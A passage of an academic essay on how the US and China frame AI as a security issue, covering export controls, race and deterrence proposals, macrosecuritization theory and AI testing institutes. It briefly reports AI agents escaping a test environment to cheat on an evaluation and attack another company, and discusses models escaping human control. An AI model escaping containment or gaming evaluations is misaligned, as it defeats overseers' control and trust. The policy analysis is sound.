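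The two Chinese fears called for different policies. In April 2023, regulators proposed that developers guarantee the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data and output, which no developer could do. Scholars objected publicly, companies including Baidu lobbied quietly, and the final rules in July were softer. Singer and Sheehan see this as part of a recurring cycle in which Beijing loosens its controls when it feels technologically weak and tightens them when it feels strong. If they are right, fear of a foreign rival can lead a government to regulate AI less, and counting speeches that present AI as a security issue will not show whether regulation is becoming stricter or looser.

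Bartley makes the stronger causal claim that American export bans deepened China's securitization of AI. China had aimed to make 70 percent of its semiconductors by 2025, but estimates for 2024 put the share at 30 percent. When the bans closed off foreign supplies, central planners decided that subsidies to industry and local governments would not be enough and took more control. In July 2025 President Xi Jinping criticized local governments for "reckless investment" in strategic industries. Bartley concludes that provinces now have less room to experiment and companies face more pressure to follow the Party's priorities. Unlike Zeng, he thinks the early results suggest that securitization is working.

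The order of events only partly supports Bartley. Beijing wanted China to make its own chips years before the US bans. One document he cites as evidence of central coordination, a data centre plan, dates from July 2021, more than a year before Washington's broad chip controls. The bans probably sped up a change that had already begun.

### From a commission's warning to a Manhattan Project

The United States framed China as a security threat before AI became part of that framing. According to Phenomenal World (2025), the Trump administration's 2017 security strategy was the first to present China's economic rise as an immediate military threat. Congress soon barred federal agencies from buying equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE.

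The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a bipartisan group of 15 executives, technologists, academics and security officials, presented AI as a matter of national survival in its 2021 final report. Its chair, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and its vice chair, Robert Work, wrote that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". Their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* closely follows the Copenhagen School's plot. They warned that China could become the world's AI leader within a decade, that the United States' room for manoeuvre was shrinking, and that most advanced chips came from a single plant 110 miles across the water from China. Their way out was to make the armed forces and intelligence agencies "AI-ready" by 2025, spend $40 billion on AI research and perhaps $35 billion on chip factories, and expect to spend hundreds of billions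 more.

Even so, this was mostly a budget request. Schmidt and Work said it was no time for "fears of deficit spending", but they compared the cost to that of the interstate highways, which Congress had funded through ordinary votes. The commissioners also did not want a complete break with China. South China Morning Post's *US must face artificial intelligence competition from China* quotes their warning that "dramatic steps to sever these ties could be costly for Americans". The Debrief reported that, after the commissioners approved the report, Schmidt named the audience they had to persuade, telling them they now had to "sell this to the key decision makers in our country".

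By October 2024 much of that audience had accepted the argument. In the Executive Office of the President's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), the Biden administration wrote that a government too slow to use AI for national security "risks losing ground to strategic competitors". It put its plans for countering adversaries' use of AI in a classified annex, and made it a national security priority to let skilled foreigners enter and work in the country. The memorandum also contains much risk-based language. Officials warned that AI could cause unintended harm, and asked the AI Safety Institute (since renamed) to run voluntary tests. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, found both threat-based and risk-based language in American government texts, and concluded that the choice depends largely on which part of the government is speaking.

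A month later the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, dropped most of the caution. The first recommendation in its *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as people at every mental task. The commission wanted Congress to authorize multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also wanted the defence secretary to give AI supplies the government's highest procurement priority, so that suppliers would have to fill the project's orders first.

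The case for a race depends on China also racing, and the evidence for that was thin. The commissioners' key findings put the United States ahead in AI models, advanced chips and total computing power, and described China's results as mixed. The findings mentioned many Chinese efforts to build advanced models, but no Chinese equivalent of the programme the commissioners were proposing. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Martina and Tong (2024) that "China is racing towards AGI", but that was the very claim that needed evidence. Zeng (2025), in *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, instead found considerable Chinese admiration for American AI and a focus on catching up. This does not rule out a race, because China's 2017 plan openly aimed at world leadership, and China may try to move ahead once it has caught up.

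### If the rival might win, sabotage the rival

In March 2025, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) drew a very different conclusion from similar premises, arguing that the best way to think about AI is "through a national security lens". Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which had gathered signatures for the extinction statement. Schmidt had chaired the 2021 commission, and Alexandr Wang at the time ran Scale AI, a company that prepares training data and sells to the Pentagon.

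In "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state racing to build superintelligence endangers every other state if it loses control of the system. If it keeps control, it may gain weapons that let it dominate the others, perhaps by finding their nuclear submarines or stopping their missiles. Rivals therefore have reason to stop the project in either case. They could covertly corrupt its training runs, attack it over the internet or, at the extreme, bomb its data centres. Because each state knows this, none should dare to bid openly for dominance. The three call this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and claim that it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

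On this reasoning, a Manhattan Project for AGI would invite the attack it was supposed to make unnecessary. Hendrycks and colleagues share the USCC's referent object and sense of urgency, but they want every state to be afraid of trying to win the race, whereas the USCC wanted the United States to win it. They also propose controls to keep AI chips away from terrorists and more chip factories in the United States.

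The proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues relies more openly on exceptional measures than any other American proposal here, since bombing another country's data centre in peacetime would be an act of war. Intelligence agencies would also struggle to identify the threat, because a training run that threatens the balance of power is harder to recognise than a missile launch and may look much like one that produces a better office assistant. Hendrycks and colleagues list setting escalation thresholds and watching rival projects among the problems that have no neat solution. A government that sets its threshold too low, or misreads what it sees, could start the conflict that deterrence was meant to prevent.

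### Controls in both directions

The United States and China both restrict trade in AI. Export controls are the clearest policy result of framing AI as a matter of national survival. World trade rules generally forbid export bans but make an exception for measures a state considers necessary to protect its essential security interests. A government that calls a chip a security matter is therefore claiming the right to impose restrictions that the rules would otherwise prohibit.

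In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to the advanced chips used to train large AI models. It also restricted chipmaking equipment and pressed other countries to do the same, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *CCP Cyber Sovereignty Contains Lessons For AI’s Future*. Singer and Sheehan write that the controls at first seemed a major, perhaps existential, risk to Chinese AI but had only a modest effect. Chinese companies had stockpiled chips, and Nvidia designed new ones that complied with the rules. By October 2026 AsiaOne was crediting the controls with helping to keep OpenAI and Anthropic in the lead, though Chinese companies were finding ways around them. Both accounts could be right, since a stockpile runs down and later models need far more chips. Beijing had to plan for the worst case in 2022 regardless, and it kept building its own supply chain even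 when that case did not occur.

The exchange sped up in 2026. On 24 April, the day DeepSeek released its V4 model, the State Department told its diplomats to warn other governments about Chinese companies that copy American models by training on their output. In *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*, Xiao objected that raising barriers in the name of national security could hold back AI everywhere. Days later, China's planning agency blocked Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company with Chinese origins (Zhang, 2026). In June, the US Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most powerful models, a restriction it later lifted. Less than two years earlier, the White House had called attracting foreign AI experts a national security priority. Officials had kept the same referent object but changed their minds about whether foreigners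 protect or endanger it.

On 16 October Beijing proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents built for defence or critical infrastructure. Exporters could need permission for models with two trillion or more parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training). Two Chinese models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max, are above that size.

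The exemptions are large. Foreigners could still use restricted models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, and the controls would not cover technology that developers had already made public. The government asked for comments until 15 November, but required exporters to register certain transfers at once. The government's public explanations differed. The commerce ministry spoke of a "security bottom line" and of keeping AI under human control, and Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) presented the revision as necessary for national security. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) called it routine management aimed at no particular country. It would be reasonable for American officials to read the revision as retaliation and for Chinese officials to reply that Washington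 had been doing the same thing for four years.

### What companies gain and lose

The proposals would clearly benefit American companies. The USCC wanted multiyear contracts for AI and cloud firms. The 2021 commission wanted tens of billions of dollars for research and chips, and its members included a director of Google Cloud. While he sat on the USCC, Helberg advised the chief executive of Palantir, which sells software to armies and intelligence agencies. Companies can also use the rivalry to oppose regulation by arguing that any rule that slows them down helps China. Axios (2025) found broad support in both parties for outcompeting China at a time when neither Congress nor the administration planned to regulate AI much.

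However, when a company asks for protection as a national asset, the government may also restrict what it can sell and to whom. Nvidia had to redesign products for one of its largest markets, Anthropic had to deal with a request to turn away foreign users, and Alibaba could need a licence to deploy its best model abroad. Companies therefore tend to like the subsidies that come with security framing but dislike the controls. Their mixed support for the framing weakens the idea that they invented the rivalry for profit.

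### The case that the rivalry is real

Many officials would say that the contest between the United States and China is real, and that scholars who study how officials talk about it have missed the obvious. They could point out that China's 2017 AI plan ordered closer integration of civilian and military work on AI. Singer and Sheehan, who are not alarmists, judge that Chinese models now compete at the frontier. American Affairs argues that only the United States and China can assemble the talent, data, energy and computing power needed to stay there. Chinese officials also have reason to worry, because American models can find and exploit weaknesses in the software China runs on. Hendrycks and colleagues add that even states with no wish to dominate compete, because no higher authority will rescue them if a rival becomes too strong.

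This is a good argument that the rivalry is real, but it does not show that the framing merely describes the rivalry. The facts about China narrow the choice of policy but do not determine it. In response to much the same rival, the 2021 commission wanted to compete while keeping research ties, the USCC wanted a crash programme, and Hendrycks and colleagues wanted mutual deterrence. The two governments have also opened talks on AI and a channel for reporting incidents.

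Timing also counts against the purely descriptive view. The USCC called for its Manhattan Project two months before DeepSeek's R1 model shocked Washington, when the commission's own findings showed an American lead. The commission's defenders can fairly answer that a prudent government acts before a rival catches up, and that R1 proved them right about the speed of Chinese progress. But R1 came from a private company, and its strength is not evidence of a state programme to reach AGI first.

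The remaining disagreement is about intentions. If Beijing mainly wants to avoid dependence and catch up, the security dilemma describes the situation fairly, and both governments could be safer if they held back. If Beijing wants the power to dictate to others, American restraint would help it do so. Chinese officials have the same question about the United States, which Schmidt and Work wrote in 2021 "must win".

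## When humanity is the thing to be protected

The scientists behind the extinction statement wanted to protect humanity, while officials in Washington and Beijing mostly wanted to protect their own countries. These aims can lead to opposite policies, even though no country would survive the end of humanity. A government that fears its rival more than it fears AI has a reason to build AI faster, while one that fears AI more has a reason to slow down and ask its rival to do the same.

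### Why nations outlast humanity as referent objects

The Copenhagen School had long held that securitization is most active at the middle level of world politics, where states, nations and similar groups face each other. In *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009), Buzan and Wæver argued that this is because such groups can easily present each other as threats, and because it is hard to find an audience for claims about individuals or the whole world.

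They then turned to the level above the middle one and introduced the term macrosecuritization for cases in which one global threat organizes many smaller securitizations. During the Cold War, for example, a government facing a local rebellion could present it as one front in a worldwide struggle with communism. Each bloc was defending its own way of life against the other, so humanity was not the referent object. Warnings about human extinction are a different type of macrosecuritizing move, in which everyone is supposed to face the same threat together.

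Securitizing moves that present humanity as the thing to be protected start at a disadvantage. According to Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, Buzan and Wæver argued that states and civilizations are more durable referent objects than humanity, possibly because they face a more clearly defined "other", which strengthens their members' sense of belonging together. A nation's citizens can usually identify people who don't belong to it, whereas humanity includes everyone.

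AI might be a partial exception, because a system that pursued its own aims would be a sort of opponent, but not one that governments know how to deal with. In *We're all going to die?*, the political scientist Seva Gunitsky (2026) doubts that nuclear deterrence theory applies. Nuclear states restrain each other because each has cities and people to lose. An AI system has no territory or population. Threatening to switch it off works only if it expects to be punished and cares about continuing to exist, which may not be true of software that can be copied to another server.

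### Sears's theory of failure

Nathan Sears's University of Toronto dissertation, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure*, is the most developed account of why these moves fail. If states care about survival above all, they should act against anything that could kill everyone. Sears tries to explain why they mostly haven't.

Sears argues that the audience is the great powers, which together decide whether a macrosecuritization succeeds, because there is no world government to speak for humanity or act on its behalf. Scientists can warn of a threat, but only these states can carry out the measures against it. In a separate paper, Sears counted only states able to threaten humanity's existence as great powers, which left China, Russia and the United States.

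Two security narratives compete for the support of great-power leaders. In "humanity securitization", the technology itself is the threat, and the sensible response is mutual restraint and some loss of sovereignty. In "national securitization", the threat is another state that might use the technology, so the response is to arm, deter and keep secrets. The great powers have a chance to agree when the first narrative prevails, but they put national power ahead of everyone's survival when the second does.

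Three variables influence which narrative wins. One is the stability of the distribution of power, since a state that expects a rival to overtake it has more to fear from holding back. Another is the power and interests of the domestic groups trying to persuade the government, such as scientists, generals and companies. The third is what political leaders believe about the threat. Macrosecuritization fails when these conditions make leaders fear a rival state more than the shared danger.

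The theory has a weakness in its definition of failure. For Sears, macrosecuritization fails when a credible speaker presents something as an existential threat to humanity and offers a way to survive it, but states do too little to reduce the danger. The Copenhagen School asked only whether the audience accepted the claim. By Sears's standard, a warning could convince every national leader and still fail because the resulting treaty was weak. This definition also guarantees that failure leaves the danger in place, so the claim worth testing is that national narratives cause the failure.

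### Atomic energy, biological weapons and AI

Sears's first case, the attempt to control atomic energy between 1942 and 1946, fits the theory well. The physicist Niels Bohr appealed to Churchill and Roosevelt before anyone had tested a bomb. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations. The plan would have given an international body control of the raw materials and a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, lists the usual explanations for the plan's failure: growing Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic political manoeuvring. The Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

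The leaders' beliefs also made international control of the bomb less likely. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the *European Journal of International Relations*, builds on Sears's account. According to the author's summary, *my new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, President Truman was only half persuaded of the need for international control, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time the danger was widely recognized, governments had built so much around the bomb that it was difficult to give up. The author thinks the same could happen with AI. If so, leaders who wait for proof that AI is an existential threat may get it only after they have come to depend on the technology.

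The second case, the Biological Weapons Convention, is closer to a success. Britain proposed a ban in 1968, President Nixon renounced American biological weapons in 1969, and states began signing the convention in 1972. However, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that states negotiated the convention only after giving up their programmes for reasons of national security. The United States wanted to make its adversaries less likely to acquire such weapons. This is awkward for Sears's argument, because national calculations helped to produce the agreement. The agreement was also weaker than it looked, because it had no inspectors and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing.

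Sears dated the third case, AI, from 2014, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. He classed it as another failure, in which governments treated AI mainly as a means to national supremacy. China's 2017 plan and the American commission's 2021 report support that reading. But he finished the dissertation before the public warnings of 2023, so the years since are a fairer test of his theory than the period he used to build it.

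Three cases are very few for three variables. Sears also surveyed other attempts, including those on nuclear proliferation, the ozone hole and climate change, some of which at least partly succeeded. *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (Uchaev and Kvartalnov, 2024) is more pessimistic. It finds that no attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons or climate change has succeeded, and that policy makers in a world of states tend to "eternalize" such threats, which presumably means accepting them as permanent. The disagreement is partly about what counts as success. The Non-Proliferation Treaty limited the spread of nuclear weapons but let five states keep theirs. Hatz cites the argument that the treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both stood to gain from stopping other states from getting nuclear weapons. That supports Sears's view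 that a stable balance of power is important, but again the motive was largely national interest.

### "Situational Awareness" and the race it predicts

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay *Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead*. He predicted that superintelligence would give whoever had it a military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons", and that the American government would run its development as a secret national project. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify the essay as threat-based national securitization. Its referent object is the "free world", represented by the United States, and the main threat is China.

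Aschenbrenner does care about humanity's survival, and he sees an American victory as the way to secure it. He argues that a lead of a year or two would let the United States spend perhaps six extra months on making superintelligence safe, whereas a lead of a month or two would not. He also says he wants a free society because he doesn't know which values are right.

Critics in the AI safety community, drawing on Sears, replied that the essay helps to create the race it describes. If American officials believe that a race is inevitable, they will start a crash programme, and Chinese officials will see it and start their own. The United States has raced without a close rival before. It continued the Manhattan Project after the German bomb project had failed, and in the late 1950s it worried about a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that did not exist. The critics also doubt that a government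 would use its lead to improve safety. Officials who had justified the project as a matter of national survival would find it hard to announce that it was now safe to wait.

There is little evidence that the essay had this effect. Five months after it appeared, the USCC recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI, which is consistent with influence but doesn't prove it. But American commissions had presented AI as a contest for national survival since at least 2021. Aschenbrenner probably made an existing narrative more vivid and urgent.

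A better reply from his defenders is that incentives, not narratives, make treaties unstable. Aschenbrenner argued that any government worried enough about superintelligence to sign a treaty would also understand how much it could gain by breaking it. "Breakout" would be too easy, so each side would race for fear that the other would.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept part of this in *The Manhattan Trap*. In their example, American leaders think there is a 10 percent chance that they would lose control of a superintelligence they built, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if they don't, an outcome they consider just as bad. Leaders who want their country to survive will build it, even though they fully believe the warnings about extinction. So Sears was right that the end of humanity is also the end of the nation, but a government can know this and still decide that its rival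 is the more likely danger.

Katzke and Futerman disagree with Aschenbrenner about what each state would do if it could trust the other. In their model, two states each choose between restraint and racing. Each gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. This is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers restraint as long as the other holds back too. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, its expected payoff is 10*p* from restraint and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, from racing. Restraint is therefore better whenever *p* is greater than one in nine.

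The numbers are only illustrative, and the result depends on them. If the payoff for racing alone were 12 instead of 2, each state would do better by racing, whatever its rival did. The trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma, and Aschenbrenner would be right about treaties. The dispute therefore depends on how good it would be to win alone. Katzke and Futerman think it would be bad, because a nuclear-armed rival might attack before the project was finished, a hurried project would be more likely to lose control, and even a controlled superintelligence would give a few people enough power to end American democracy. Aschenbrenner is more confident that researchers could solve the control problem with enough time.

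In the same model, narratives matter in a trust dilemma, where a widely read essay can start a race by lowering each government's estimate of *p*. Such an essay changes little in a prisoner's dilemma, because both sides would race anyway.

Events since 2024 support Katzke and Futerman's view of the value of winning. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped from a test environment to cheat on an evaluation, and they were far weaker than a superintelligence. But the case also depends on each state being able to check on the other. Katzke and Futerman argue that inspectors could easily tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI. This is the least convincing part of their case, because private companies now build the most advanced models and sell them to the public.

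### When national security protects other countries too

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells reject the idea that national securitization must undermine global safety. They borrow Buzan and Wæver's distinction between positive and negative links. The link is positive when states share a threat, so that measures one state takes to protect itself also protect others. It is negative when states regard each other as the threat.

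The main example Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give is a government worried that terrorists will use AI to make biological weapons. It might require developers to limit what their models can do in biology, and tighten checks on orders for synthetic DNA. Its aim is to protect its own citizens, but a pandemic would cross borders, so these measures make people elsewhere safer too. Other governments have the same motive, since no state wants private groups to have such weapons. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells add that a government can act at home sooner than it can negotiate a treaty. They see domestic action as a possible first step towards wider cooperation, as it was with biological weapons.

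A harder test is the theft of model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained AI system. Anyone who copies them can run the model. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggest that the US government might order companies to protect their weights from China, and that this would also keep dangerous models from terrorists and slow their spread. The argument seems right for the models companies sell today, because China would lose a quick way to catch up but would hardly have a reason to go to war.

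The argument fails if the weights belong to a project meant to dominate other states. Katzke and Futerman describe a dilemma. If China can steal the weights, the American lead disappears. If it cannot, it may conclude that only an attack can stop the project, and very tight security could make an attack easier by concentrating the work in a few places. Security that keeps out terrorists can therefore frighten a nuclear power, depending on what it thinks is being protected. Such security also prevents some of the openness that negotiators would need.

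Gunitsky's preferred comparison also supports the middle position. He likens AI to an army, which a government needs to be strong but which could overthrow it. Autocrats who fear a coup promote loyal officers over able ones and split up the chain of command. This makes their armies worse at fighting other states, but they accept this weakness because they fear the army more. A government might restrain its own AI for the same selfish reason, without any concern for humanity. As in Sears's theory, it would have to fear the AI more than the foreign rival.

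### Who speaks for humanity?

Sears also wanted to change how governments make policy. In 2020 he proposed "existential security", a framework with humanity as its referent object, as an alternative to national security and to "human security", which focuses on individuals. *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) applies the framework to nuclear weapons and argues that neglecting existential security also defeats the purpose of national security, which is survival.

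In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) credit Sears as the first to think carefully about what security means for existential risk, but they worry about who would use the idea. Since humanity has no government, a particular government or group of experts will have to decide what threatens it and what to do. Powerful states could then pursue "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity". Hobson and Corry note that colonizers used words such as "humanity" and "civilization" to exclude the people they called savages. They also note that talk of one vulnerable species hides how unequally people cause and suffer catastrophes.

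Their second objection is about scale. National security practices such as secrecy and emergency powers developed within states, and applying them to the whole planet could require something like a world state. Existential security also covers distant risks as well as imminent threats, so the list of things to guard against might never end. They cite Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", the idea that some future invention could let small groups destroy civilization. Bostrom considered worldwide surveillance as a way to prevent this.

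The first objection has a precedent in the Baruch Plan. The United States presented its proposal as serving all humanity, and Soviet leaders saw an attempt to keep them from getting a bomb. A worldwide limit on training AI would raise the same suspicion if the United States proposed it while its companies were ahead. That is a better reason to give weaker states a real part in drafting and enforcing the limit than to drop humanity as a referent object, because national security would probably replace it, and powerful states dominate that too. Hobson and Corry leave open whether existential security would bring necessary collective action or only erode ordinary politics.

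### Washington and Beijing in 2026

Both of Sears's narratives appeared in Beijing within days of each other in September 2026. Gunitsky points out that China's state security minister wrote that American AI posed serious risks to Chinese infrastructure, while the internet regulator warned about advanced models escaping their test environments. After a summit that month, Washington announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). A few weeks later, Beijing proposed its new export controls.

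The humanity narrative appeared in November in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, which Party officials read. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026) warned that advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

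Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen the same month. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and that the Chinese account referred to keeping AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

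Leaders' beliefs seem to have changed the most of Sears's three variables, at least in public. The balance of power in AI is still unsettled. Domestic pressure is mixed, since some American company heads now want agreements with China while others in Washington want to win the race. Beijing may also have a national interest in talking about humanity, because the country that is behind gains the most from a slowdown. So far neither government has accepted a limit on what it may build, and diplomats in 1946 failed to agree on limits even with a detailed plan.

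| If both governments mainly fear | and they accept binding, verified limits on AI | and they accept no such limits |
|---|---|---|
| AI itself | Supports Sears | Counts against him, though mildly, since he said only that this narrative makes agreement possible |
| Each other | Counts strongly against him, and supports Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells | Supports Sears |

The table is useful only if analysts decide which fear is dominant before they know the outcome. Otherwise they can blame any failed negotiation on nationalism and credit any treaty to concern for humanity. The new incident channel might give them an early sign of which fear is dominant. If an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese hospital's network, officials in Beijing would have to decide whether to describe the break-in as the act of an escaped AI or as an attack by the United States.

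## Security made through routine government work

Before anyone in Beijing could decide how to describe such a break-in, someone would have to examine the AI agents' logs, and it would matter whether that person worked for a standards agency or an intelligence service. Much of what governments do about AI is routine work like this, including tests, contracts and staff transfers that few people hear about. Some scholars think such work does as much as any speech to turn an issue into a security matter.

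### Bigo, Huysmans and the people who manage insecurity

Didier Bigo, Jef Huysmans and others, sometimes called the Paris School, study professionals who deal with insecurity, such as police officers, border guards and intelligence officers. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka review their work in *‘Securitization’ revisited*. Bigo found that these professionals had come to handle migration, asylum, terrorism and drug trafficking together, as parts of a "security continuum". Officials who dealt with asylum worked alongside those who dealt with terrorism and came to see asylum as a security problem too, without anyone having to declare that asylum seekers threatened the nation's survival. Other views, such as that asylum results from global inequality, became less influential.

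Routine government databases can become security tools. Eurodac, the European Union's fingerprint database for asylum seekers, began operating in 2003 to help work out which country should consider a claim. The EU later let police search it when investigating terrorism and other serious crimes, although the asylum seekers had done nothing new. Balzacq argued that linking the EU's databases drew more officials into security work and changed how some of them saw their jobs. Huysmans observed that technology and data "often precede and pre-structure political framing".

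Exceptional measures come last in the Copenhagen School's account, but in the practice-based account the measures can come first, need not be exceptional, and may never become known to the public. For example, Basaran studied the waiting zones where governments hold foreigners inside airports, and found that ordinary laws can create them. Researchers who take the practice-based approach do not have to find out what an audience accepted, which is difficult, but they can no longer use broken rules as the test of whether securitization has happened.

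Defenders of the speech-act account can reply that practices consist partly of speech. Someone has to define in writing who counts as a suspect before a database can list suspects, and a new government unit needs terms of reference and a case for its budget. The Paris School's own concepts allow for this. It borrowed the term *dispositif* from the philosopher Michel Foucault, who used it for a network that includes laws and scientific statements as well as institutions and buildings. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka think the two approaches are compatible, and many researchers combine them.

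The reply is correct, but it doesn't save the original theory. Terms of reference are speech, but they aren't dramatic warnings, and hardly anyone outside the government reads them. The reply does show that researchers can study security practice through dull documents.

### What to look for in a testing body

For a government body that tests AI, those documents can answer five questions.

| Question | Answer that suggests security practice | Answer that suggests ordinary regulation |
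|---|---|---|
| Which ministry holds the mandate? | Interior, defence or an intelligence agency | Science, trade or consumer protection |
| Who works there? | Staff on loan from security agencies | Engineers, economists, specialists in the product |
| What is secret? | The standard and the overall result | Trade secrets and details that would help an attacker |
| Which harms do staff test for? | Weapons, cyber-attacks, foreign influence | Accidents, errors and bias as well |
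| Who receives the results? | Security officials | The company, civilian regulators and the public |

No single answer settles the matter. A science ministry can run a secret laboratory, and an intelligence agency can publish advice on choosing passwords.

### The British institute

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. He barely made a securitizing move, although the conference was an ideal place for one. In his *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" and spoke at length about economic growth, which he said the country could not have without reducing AI's risks. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) told the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's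 focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

The practical changes revealed more than the speech. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. DIGIT reported that the institute would also work with the defence ministry's science laboratory, and Sims reported that it would draw on the National Cyber Security Centre. A critic quoted in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* complained that the government had explicitly cut bias from the institute's scope. This looks like Bigo's continuum, with fraud, abuse images and biological weapons now grouped together as security problems and unfair decisions by software placed elsewhere.

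It is unclear how much the renaming changed. Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", as Public Sector Executive reported, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. If they were right, the practice came before the name, as Huysmans would expect, and the securitization of British AI policy began more than a year before the Munich speech.

In late 2026 the AI Security Institute still publishes a good deal. It tested the hacking abilities of two Chinese models that anyone can download, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found that they performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The institute put this finding on its website, although a foreign rival's progress in hacking is a classic security topic. It has also published research in *Science* on how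 AI models persuade people, a subject that interests election officials and advertisers as much as it interests intelligence agencies.

The institute may be moving closer to the centre of government. Its website places it in the science and technology department, while a government page for the AI Security Institute places it in the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. The Cabinet Office announced in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) that Leung would also be security advisor to the government's AI Taskforce. In November the institute's two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote directly to the prime minister, and his office published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) the next day. These are signs of importance, but the Cabinet Office coordinates many kinds of policy, and letters from intelligence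 agencies to the prime minister are not usually published.

The institute also has very little power. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it cannot legally compel a company to share a model and depends on goodwill. It is therefore poorly placed to impose exceptional measures on anyone. In *The UK's AI Security Institute* (2026), Taylor describes it as on a "delicate path", keeping Britain in touch with American and Chinese developments while calls for regulation grow.

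### The American centre

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The new name contained neither "safety" nor "security", but his department told the centre to lead unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks, to look for hidden flaws and foreign influence in rivals' AI, and to work with defence and intelligence agencies. That September the centre published a comparison of DeepSeek's models with American ones. Its staff measured performance, cost and resistance to hijacking. They also measured how often the models repeated the Chinese Communist Party's narratives, which most product regulators don't check.

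By May 2026, the government could evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before their release, in classified environments if necessary. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that houses the centre, announced the agreements allowing this in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with weakened safeguards or none, so that staff could see what the models could do. Experts from across government could take part through a national security task force. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), the Commerce Department had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

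A month later, on 2 June, President Trump issued an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that requires officials to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. The order gives the most important decision, which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency that intercepts foreign communications. Developers may give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security lead this work, and the Commerce Department is only consulted.

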